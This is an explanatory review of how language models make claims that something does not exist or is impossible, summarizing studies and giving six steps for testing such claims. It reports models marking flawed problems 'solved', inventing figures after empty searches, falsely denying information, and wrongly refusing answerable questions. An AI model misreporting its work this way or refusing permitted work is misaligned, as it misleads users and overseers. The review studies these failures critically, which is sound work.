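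Later results are mixed. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found that a model's judgements about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

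Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reconciliation in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained small programs to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. Because models tend to get the same questions right, another model's activity can also predict success, so they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activity gave a small but consistent advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

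The study examined the models' internals, not their outputs about themselves. Its results suggest that a model's output "I don't know that fact" could draw on information outsiders lack, but they don't show that it does. The study found no such information for "I can't solve that equation".

### Instructions and training to deny

Developers sometimes have a reason to keep a model from answering. A model asked for its system prompt can withhold the text by saying "I can't share my instructions", but if it has instructions, it would be false to say "I have no instructions". Anthropic's published constitution for Claude allows the model to keep a system prompt confidential but not to lie about it. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, makes a similar distinction for developers' confidential instructions. Neither document shows how often the models comply.

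Training can have a similar effect without any instruction in the conversation. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to answer questions on subjects sensitive for its provider or its policies, even when the user reworded them. On other subjects, it readily compared and speculated without needing inside sources. The paper concludes that a lack of information can't fully explain the refusals. That is plausible but hard to prove from conversations alone, because a model that can analyse one company may still lack the facts about another.

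A developer can also train a model to avoid discussing a political event without removing information about it from the weights. If the model then outputs "I have no information about that", the sentence is false as a report about the model, and even a model with perfect access to its own states might produce it. A reader who gets this reply can conclude only that the model didn't give the information this time.

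## What does a model mean by "impossible"?

When a model calls something in the world impossible, it may be making one of at least five kinds of claim, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

### Five senses of one word

These examples concern the invented drug from earlier sections.

| Sense | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | "A tablet can't contain both less than 5 mg and more than 10 mg of the drug" | Only a mistake in the reasoning, or a reading of the words on which the amounts don't conflict |
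| Against the laws of nature | "An unplugged fridge can't keep the drug cold forever in a warm room" | A repeatable observation of a fridge that does, which would show that the supposed law is wrong or doesn't apply |
| Beyond present means | "Nobody can make a version that lasts ten years without a fridge" | A method that already exists |
| Never yet done | "You can't give this drug as a nasal spray", because nobody has | One earlier case |
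| Unlikely or unfamiliar | "You can't be allergic to it", because such allergies are very rare | One allergic patient |

Only a contradiction or a law of nature rules something out for good, so a claim about what people can do now can go out of date. If a chemist invents a long-lasting version next year, "nobody can make one" will no longer be true. A model that doesn't search could easily still say it if the invention came after its knowledge cutoff.

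The nasal spray claim depends on an absence claim, that nobody has ever given the drug that way, so it is only as reliable as the records. Even if the records are complete, a spray might work but never have been tried. In the allergy example, a single case would refute "can't", but refuting "very rare" would require counting patients.

### "Open" does not mean unsolvable

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of math problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to some problems that the site listed as open. Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution.

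The label was therefore accurate as a report of what Bloom knew, but false if taken to mean "nobody has solved this." Anyone who took it that way could also mistake GPT-5's literature search for new mathematics.

Even a problem that really is unsolved may have a solution. In mathematics, a proof that something can't be done also counts as a solution. If a problem asks whether a certain set of numbers exists, finding the set would solve it, and so would proving that there is none. A model that turns "open" into "impossible" goes from "Bloom knows of no solution" to "nobody has found one", then to "nobody could find one", without evidence for either step.

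### Impossible or merely improbable?

To test whether models distinguish the impossible from the improbable, researchers have examined the probability a model gives to a sentence, the activity inside the model, and the answers it writes. The results differ across these three methods.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five early models gave to pairs of similar sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible. They were less consistent in favoring "The nanny tutored the boy" over "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but possible.

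But the possible sentence in these pairs was also the typical one, so a model could succeed by favouring typical sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated possibility from typicality by using pairs in which the possible sentence was the odd one. For example, they compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible but fits the topic of cars. In pairs like this, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Pythia models of all sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, failed to rise above chance on these pairs at any point in training.

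Michaelov and colleagues tested only one kind of impossibility, a lifeless thing doing something only a living being can do. They also used models that had only been pretrained, so their results don't show what a chat assistant would say if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found a more orderly pattern. They wrote 70 phrases with four kinds of ending, such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (*inconceivable*, meaning it makes no sense in any imaginable world). On average, GPT-2 and Llama 3 models gave the endings decreasing probabilities in that order. Counts of word sequences in a very large collection of text didn't reproduce the order, so the models had probably learned more than which words occur together. The models may have done better here because these phrases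 didn't systematically pair an impossible word that fits the topic with a possible one that doesn't.

People don't separate these categories sharply either. When Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the phrases, their answers matched the researchers' labels for 63 percent of the impossible events and 55 percent of the improbable ones. They called 7 percent of the improbable events impossible.

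In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activations for pairs of sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible. They averaged the differences to get a direction that separated the two categories, then checked which of two new sentences lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this method matched or outperformed sentence probabilities for every pair of categories in the new test sets.

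It also did better on pairs designed to mislead, such as research funded by a microscope and research funded by a traveler. Some of these pairs came from the same earlier study as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. Models therefore seem to have information about the distinction that their word probabilities don't reliably reflect. Michaelov and colleagues call sentences like the microscope one impossible, while Lepori and colleagues call them inconceivable.

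Lepori and colleagues then used the internal directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are some of the examples they give for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, in percent:

| Someone is about to… | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from sentence probability | People who called it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
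| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

A model can have this information without using it in an answer. Lepori and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that changing these directions changes what a model writes.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on words such as "impossible", "unlikely" and "possible". The models consistently put "impossible" at about zero, as people do. They rated "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher than people do, so a person may take a model's "unlikely" to be closer to "impossible" than the model's own number suggests. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Earlier studies found that people split over this word, with some putting it near zero and others near fifty.

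If "can't" means "impossible", "you can't be allergic to it" is too strong for a rare allergy by the models' own numbers. But Petridis and colleagues tested the words in isolation, so models may interpret "impossible" correctly in such a test and still use it for things that are only rare.

### One example or every case

One example proves that something is possible. If a chemist makes one stable batch of a drug as a syrup, a stable syrup is possible. But a hundred failed recipes don't prove that it's impossible, because the next one might work. Proving it impossible would take an argument that covers every recipe, such as a law of chemistry that rules them all out.

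A small puzzle shows the difference. Let *a* mean that Anna works on Monday and *b* that Ben does. A manager wants a rota that satisfies four conditions, which logicians call *clauses*:

- a or b: at least one of them works.
- a or not b: if Ben works, so does Anna.
- not a or b: if Anna works, so does Ben.
- not a or not b: they don't both work.

An *assignment* makes each variable true or false, so there are four possible assignments. Each of them breaks exactly one clause:

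| Anna | Ben | Clause it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | not a or not b |
| Works | Off | not a or b |
| Off | Works | a or not b |
| Off | Off | a or b |

No rota satisfies all four conditions, so the conditions are *unsatisfiable* together. But every rota satisfies three of them, and if the manager drops any one condition, the rota that broke it will work. Someone who checks only three conditions, or only three rotas, can't show that the task is impossible.

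A proof can cover every case without listing each one. Whether or not Ben works, the first two clauses together require Anna to work and the last two require her not to, so none of the four rotas satisfies all the clauses.

Such arguments matter because the number of assignments doubles with each new variable, reaching more than 33 million with 25 variables. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution by testing it against each clause, but mathematicians know of no method that guarantees a short proof for every unsatisfiable set. Readers can therefore ask a model to show any solution it claims exists, but if it claims there is none, it has to supply an argument.

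### Formulas with no solution

Sets of clauses like these, also called *formulas*, make a good test because conventional programs can determine whether they have a solution. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas with three terms in each clause.

Zhang and colleagues began with random formulas of 75 variables. These formulas nearly always have a solution if there are few clauses per variable and almost never do if there are many. The change is sharp, at around 4.26 clauses per variable, and conventional solvers have to try the most options near that point. The researchers asked the models to report how often they made a choice or backtracked, but the reported counts generally didn't peak there. They conclude that these counts mostly don't reflect a real search. If so, a model's claim to have tried every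 case is poor evidence that it did.

Several models had good overall scores even though they tended to call every formula satisfiable. To expose this, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. By this measure, the models did poorly on these formulas, especially those with more than 25 variables. Formulas with two terms per clause, like the rota puzzle, are easier, and a fast method can solve them. GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model did very well on these, even with more than 50 variables.

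Llama models with 70 billion weights are particularly prone to claiming that a problem has a solution when it has none. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The study also checked whether the models could produce a satisfying assignment.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly for 52.6 percent of satisfiable formulas at the "frontier" levels of difficulty, but for 15.9 percent of unsatisfiable ones. It wrongly claimed a solution for 80 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas. One explanation the paper considers is that the model checks an assignment when the task calls for a proof by contradiction. Llama 3 is an old model, so these rates don't describe the models of late 2026.

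### Impossible problems in engineering and mathematics

The newest models can be very good at recognising an impossible problem when a given value conflicts with the rest. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that matches this, but in the impossible version the gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

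Yang and Wang used two independent methods of calculation to verify the answers and the contradictions. They told the models to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", but didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at mechanics didn't guarantee that a model would reject impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 other valid problems but rejected only seven impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

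Some models identified the flaw but still reported success. Together, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 identified the gauge reading as inconsistent and calculated the answer without it. An engineer who read the whole reply might find that useful, but software that read only the status would treat the impossible problem as solved. AI raters, not people, judged whether the replies mentioned the flaw, though numerical checks supported the finding that the models had answered corrected problems.

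The older Claude Sonnet 5 made a different mistake. In 14 of the 30 cases, it ran a check that could have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. For the beam, it took the contradictory gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

"Cannot solve" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the problem has no solution. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

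Results in advanced mathematics have been worse, though for older models. *Soohak* (2026), a set of 439 new problems written by 64 mathematicians, includes some that are *ill-posed*, meaning they have no justified answer as stated. The correct response is to point this out, but none of the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so for more than half of the ill-posed problems. Flaws may also be harder to find in research mathematics than in a problem where a gauge reading contradicts a calculation.

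Whoever writes such a test has to establish that its problems are unsolvable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses models to plant a contradiction in a solvable competition problem. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then looks for the contradiction. If it fails, it tries again with a description of what to look for. A model that has been told what to find may agree too easily, so it matters that the researchers also checked the final test set by hand.

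According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), earlier studies of internal activity suggest that models often register that a mathematics problem is unsolvable without saying so. The paper looks for separate signals of whether the model recognises that the problem is unsolvable and whether it will say so. The written answer usually matches the second signal. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) notes that a model's assessment often changes as it works on an unsolvable problem, which makes it hard to assign a single verdict to its written reasoning.

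### When "impossible" means "too hard"

Models also call solvable problems unsolvable. In Yang and Wang's test, most models rarely did this, but gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and only 10 impossible ones. Each time, the only reason it gave was that the calculation was difficult to do by hand. If valid and impossible problems were equally common, 58 percent of this model's "cannot solve" replies would be for valid problems.

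Difficulty seems to have a similar effect in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). The models could return an empty answer when a problem about preferences had no solution. Some rarely returned one for problems of size 10 but did so far more often for problems of size 30, apparently because they gave up on the calculation. This can look like skill at recognising impossible problems, because an empty answer is correct when there is no solution. Most models' accuracy on problems without a solution collapsed when the prompt no longer offered the empty answer.

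A test that includes only impossible problems would miss a model's tendency to call solvable problems impossible. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a clear case of this in a related task, answering questions from a supplied text that might be contradictory or incomplete. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60 percent of those it could have answered. It also often gave the wrong reason for refusing.

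The reason a model gives can help a reader tell an impossible problem from a hard one. In Yang and Wang's test, the models other than gpt-oss-120b rejected 279 impossible problems and named the planted flaw in 275 of those replies. An engineer can check a statement such as "the gauge contradicts the calculated uplift", but "this is too hard to calculate by hand" is no reason to think the problem has no solution.

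## How can such claims be tested?

Someone told that "there are no studies of this drug in children" can test the claim in six steps. The first four are checks on the text the model received and on what it can recall. The fifth is a search for such studies in other sources, and the sixth applies to claims that something is impossible. A user who only wanted to know what the leaflet mentions can stop once that is clear.

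### Step 1: Ask what the claim covers

The user can start by asking the model which sources the claim covers and whether each one covers everything relevant to the question. The reply may be wrong, because a model can misdescribe what it did, but the user can check much of it. Many chat programs show whether a search ran. If the reply mentions a search and the record shows none, the claim can't rest on search results, and the model may have recalled nothing. If the reply names the leaflet, the user can search the leaflet for "child", "paediatric" and "years". A real study there would refute both the claim about the leaflet and the claim about the world, but finding none supports only the claim about the leaflet.

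Making a model describe its evidence can also improve its answer. When Min and colleagues had models fill in a form about what the question and the evidence covered, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 73.7 percent with a plain prompt to 87.9 percent. The form came with a rule, which probably produced most of the gain, since the rule alone gave 83.5 percent. For Gemma, the rule alone worked better than the form.

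It also helps to ask about each source separately. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question. On questions that no known paper answered, three models wrongly claimed 138 times that a paper came close to answering them. When the models checked the papers one at a time, usually with the full text, they rejected 120 of those claims. On another set of questions, they kept 230 of 245 correct claims of the same kind. These counts are approximate because another model call was used to judge which claims were wrong.

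### Step 2: Try the question on known cases

The second step is to ask the model similar questions whose answers the tester already knows. A study that certainly exists serves as a *positive control*. If the model answers that this study does not exist, its failure to recall a similar study is weak evidence that there is none.

Nik Khah sets a good example for this step by starting each batch of searches with a sentence known to be present, since a broken index also returns zero results. One such check shows that the search works at all, but measuring how often a model misses things takes many checks.

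The tester also needs invented items, since a model that denies everything would deny the imaginary studies too. Zyskind made some by replacing the name of a real thing in a question with an invented name that returned no hits in scholarly or web searches. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that searches a local library of papers, used 80 invented DOIs (the codes that identify papers) and checked them against the Crossref registry. Such checks matter because inventions can turn out to be real. Nik Khah changed a word in each of twelve famous lines, and two of the results were variants that people had written. Similarly, a tester who invents a trial of a common antibiotic in Lyon may well describe one that took place.

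Invented items should also look like the real ones. Two people rated Jung and Gonen's invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real terms, but found the invented names of events, places and works less specific than real ones. A model might reject such a name because it is vague, and the test would then overstate how well the model recognises imaginary things.

For a document or search index, a tester can ask the same question with the relevant text present and then with it removed, for example about a leaflet with and without its sentence about children. It is hard to be sure that no other mention remains. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

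### What the counts are worth

Suppose a tester collects 40 real studies of little-used drugs in children, invents 40 more, and asks a language model about each in the same words and with the same settings. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model denies it | Model accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real studies | 4 | 36 |
| 40 invented studies | 38 | 2 |

The model denies the existence of 10 percent of the real studies and 95 percent of the invented ones. By the odds rule, a denial multiplies the odds that a study exists by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the chance that it exists was 50 percent before the answer, the odds fall from 1 to 0.105, a chance of about 10 percent. If the chance was 90 percent, perhaps because the user saw the study in a bibliography, the odds fall from 9 to 0.95, a chance of about 49 percent. The tester should count any "I don't know" replies separately,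 not as denials.

Forty controls give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. With 4 misses, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 percent. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the result, keeping the model's rate of denying invented studies at 95 percent.

| Chance before the denial | Miss rate 4% | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 19% |
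| 90% | 27% | 49% | 69% |

A model that recognizes every real study in the test may still miss others. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* controls is (1 − m)ⁿ. This stays above 5 percent until m reaches about 3/n, so no misses in 40 controls is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 7.5 percent. At that rate, a study that was 90 percent likely to exist would still have a 42 percent chance of existing after the model denied it. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 controls without a miss.

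These intervals allow for chance but not for controls that are easier than the real case. Zyskind reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 40 questions that published papers had answered. When the list of papers it was given included the one that answered the question, it judged all 40 to have been studied. When that paper was missing, it judged 92 percent of the questions to have been studied if it could name the paper from memory in a separate test, but only 21 percent if it couldn't. The 21 percent figure comes from just 14 questions. Still, a test that always supplied the answering paper would have found no misses.

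Invented items can also be too easy to tell apart from real ones. Nik Khah's AUC for famous lines was 0.83 when they were compared with the one-word edits, but 0.94 when the same lines were compared with newly written sentences in a different style. For a small trial in a regional journal, the controls should therefore be other small trials in regional journals, and the invented trials should be just as obscure.

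### Step 3: Ask by another route

A model that denies that the Hungarian trial exists may still recall it when the question changes. A tester who already has the paper can check this in several ways.

| Route | Example | How a right answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the question | "Which drugs has this hospital tested on children?" | The model may list common drugs until one fits |
| Offer choices | "Which of these four hospitals ran the trial?" | Guessing succeeds one time in four |
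| Supply surrounding text | The start of the paper, up to the drug's name | The text may give the name away |
| Allow more reasoning | The same question with reasoning switched on | The model may have deduced the answer |

A right answer that the model could not have guessed or deduced refutes the claim that its weights contain nothing about the trial. It doesn't show that the first answer misreported what the model could recall at that moment. If every route fails, that is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing about it. Neither result settles what was in the training data.

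If the tester doesn't know whether there was a trial, asking the model another way can only produce a lead. The model may name a hospital, a year or a title that the tester can look up, but it may have invented that detail.

A model can also succeed at multiple choice just by eliminating the few wrong options written for each question. To prevent this, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combined the options from five questions about the same passage into one list. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 70 to 47 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 96 to 92 percent. A weak model that picks the right hospital from four may therefore have just ruled out the other three as implausible.

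Eltahir and colleagues then deleted the right answers to two questions in each group of five. In one format, the model received the combined list and an instruction that "none" was allowed. In the other, each question had its own options, including a printed "none of these". With the printed option, all eleven models gave fewer false answers to the questions whose right answer was gone. But ten of the eleven also chose "none" more often when the right answer was there. These are three of the results, in percent:

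| Model | False answers: combined list | False answers: printed "none" | False abstentions: combined list | False abstentions: printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

The formats also differed in the number of options, so the printed "none" may not explain the whole change, and the models answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A tester should still expect the format to affect both kinds of error, and should use the same format for the controls as for the real question.

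### Short answers, leading questions and repeats

A yes/no question can get a model to state plainly that something does not exist when its longer answer obscures this. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and the models could not find them in their searches. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it called 98 percent of the questions unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said this plainly for only 8 percent, and it usually gave the impression that others had done most of the research. The other five systems also called more questions unstudied in yes/no answers than in ordinary ones, by 30 to 62 percentage points.

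All 40 questions had the same right answer, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. But on a mixed set of studied and unstudied questions, the six systems gave the correct yes/no answer 89 to 99 percent of the time, so they weren't answering "no" to everything. The reviewers and searches used to label questions as unstudied may have missed earlier studies.

Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind used a set of altered research questions and replaced the most similar paper on the model's list with one that shared only the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent. Asking a model to begin with its judgement helped less, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered. It is therefore better to get the yes or no in a separate conversation and ask about related work afterwards.

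A question's wording can also suggest an answer. "What dose did the 2014 Lisbon trial use?" assumes that the trial took place, and models accept imaginary things more readily when a question assumes they are real. A tester should first ask whether the trial took place. More reasoning may make models less likely to be misled by a leading question. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning from low to medium, the share of invented terms it explained as if they were real fell from 55 to 41 percent. They counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before giving one.

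Objecting to a denial is another way of leading the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tester replies "I'm sure there is one" to every denial in the worked example, and the model withdraws 3 of its 4 false denials and 30 of its 38 correct ones. The model would have withdrawn about the same share of both, so a withdrawal would be no evidence that the study exists. Asking again in a new conversation, without the objection, avoids the problem.

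Repeating the same question adds less evidence than asking it the first time, unless the denials are independent. Two independent denials would multiply the odds by 0.105 twice, or by about 0.011 in total. But if the model never learned of the trial, it may deny it every time, in which case the second denial adds no evidence. To measure how much evidence ten denials in a row provide, a tester can ask about each control ten times and count how many real studies the model denies every time.

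### Step 4: Replace "is anything missing?" with a list

Step 4 applies to claims that a document, such as a leaflet, is complete. Models find more omissions when they check listed items one at a time, so the tester should list what the leaflet ought to contain and ask about each item. If the model finds no mention of kidney disease, the tester can search the leaflet for that phrase and its synonyms. Finding any of them shows that the model was wrong, while a careful search that finds none supports the model's claim about the leaflet. If the leaflet contains every item, it is complete as far as the list goes.

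The list itself is the weak point, and an expert's document isn't always a safe source for it. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. A list copied from one of those notes would have had the same gaps as the note. The researchers built their lists from the transcripts instead. When they tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had put in.

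### Step 5: Search a source whose coverage you know

The first four steps can show what a leaflet contains or how often a model misses things, but testing the claim about the world requires evidence from outside the leaflet and the model. The best source has clearly defined coverage. Suppose a national register lists every trial authorised in the country since 2005. If a working search finds no trial of the drug in children, that supports "no authorised trial here since 2005". It doesn't rule out earlier trials, foreign trials or unauthorised ones. One genuine record of a completed trial in children refutes the claim about the world.

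When an AI agent searches a database and reports "not found", the result may be empty only because the database couldn't interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a commercial service for finding people. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned none and gave no error. When the company size was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size given.

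Li and colleagues then gave models ordinary tasks that required this kind of search. One search field accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only one example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name that didn't work. The failures stopped when the researchers put the accepted names into the tool's machine-readable description.

In 94 runs, the agent's last search returned nothing although matching records existed. The agent tried a different value in only 11 of these runs, and it never recovered the records. In 41 percent of the 94, it told the user that there were no such people or that the number was zero, sometimes with a caveat. In another 12 percent, it invented a figure. The researchers chose to study this fault, so these rates don't show how often a typical "not found" is wrong. The same experiment on two other services produced no false empty results. The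 researchers have ties to the company whose software they used to reach the services.

One test is to repeat an empty search without its filter. If that returns records, the service is working, but the filter may still be broken. A positive control, a search that should return records, tests the filter too. Suppose a search of a trial register for a drug, limited to "children", returns nothing. The tester can run the same limited search for an antibiotic that doctors have certainly tested on children. If that also returns nothing, the register may use "paediatric" or an age range instead, and the first result is no evidence about the drug.

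Another check is whether the results are consistent with one another. For instance, a search for trials in children that finished after 2010 can't correctly return more records than a search for all trials in children. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes having software check every result for this kind of consistency and repeat the query if the result fails. It also helps to check whether the results are complete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then describes as "the records".

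### Agents that rarely report "not found"

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and answer when the search found nothing useful. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (*Search Engines Never Say No*, 2026) ran 557 questions on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the passages that contained the answers and once without them. An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even if none contains the answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 used such a tool on the index without the answers, it replied "unknown" or something similar to at most 2 percent of the questions. About half of its answers were wrong or hedged, and about 41 percent were right even though no passage it saw contained the answer, so it must have recalled them.

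The researchers then had the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B answered "unknown" to more than 90 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from about 14 percent, but Opus 5.5 still did so for less than 5 percent. Telling Opus in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence worked better, raising its figure to about 20 percent.

The exact message also mattered. On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" 25 percent of the time after an empty list and 34 percent after an explanation that the index might lack the information. When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", it answered "unknown" 70 percent of the time. Whether an agent reports "not found" can therefore depend on how a programmer worded an error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that dishonest replies after a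 failed tool call fell by about a factor of ten when the prompt included one extra sentence naming a failure state the agent could report.

A long search isn't necessarily thorough, since twenty queries to a broken source are no better than one. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents used a search tool that had stopped giving useful results. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of the questions, and most kept searching.

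Agreement between agents can mislead for a similar reason. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), three agents that search for scientific papers all failed to find any correct paper on 20 of 1,111 queries (under 2 percent), although each looked at hundreds of candidates per query on average. If all three had reported "not found" on those queries, all three would have been wrong. Searching a different database by hand is a better check than using a third agent on the same database.

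Asking for several papers at once is another source of error. *PaperAsk* (2025) reports that GPT-5 refused 66 percent of such requests, although it could retrieve the same papers when asked for them individually. A title search would also have found them easily. Before accepting "I couldn't find these studies", a user should ask for each one separately and search for its exact title.

### Step 6: For "impossible", ask for a proof and look for a counterexample

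If a model claims that something can't be done, the user should ask which conditions or laws rule it out. The answer "It's too complicated" doesn't support any claim about the world. If the answer is that nobody has done it yet, the claim is really an absence claim, and step 5 applies.

When the model claims a contradiction, it should name the conditions that conflict and show each step of the argument. For example, if it claims that the first three conditions in the puzzle about Anna and Ben's rota conflict, a rota in which both people work refutes the claim. For larger puzzles, a program can check a proof step by step without relying on the model. A correct proof shows that the conditions the model wrote down conflict. Someone still has to check that they match what the manager meant, because "Anna prefers not to work with Ben" is not the same as "Anna can't work with Ben".

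For a claim about nature, an expert should check both the law it relies on and whether that law applies to the case. "The drug can't survive in a syrup because water breaks it down" may be true of ordinary syrups but irrelevant to one made without water. A single syrup in which the drug stays stable would refute the claim, but failed recipes support it only weakly.

The user can also test the model on problems with known answers. Half should be impossible, and half should be close copies that have a solution and are just as long and difficult. If the model calls the solvable problems impossible as often as it does the impossible ones, an answer of "impossible" from it is no evidence either way.

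"I can't open the file" is easier to test. The user can check that the file-reading tool is available and tell the model to open the file. If the model then correctly quotes a line it could only have read there, the claim was false. If it fails, the user can try a small file that is known to work, because the first file may be the problem.
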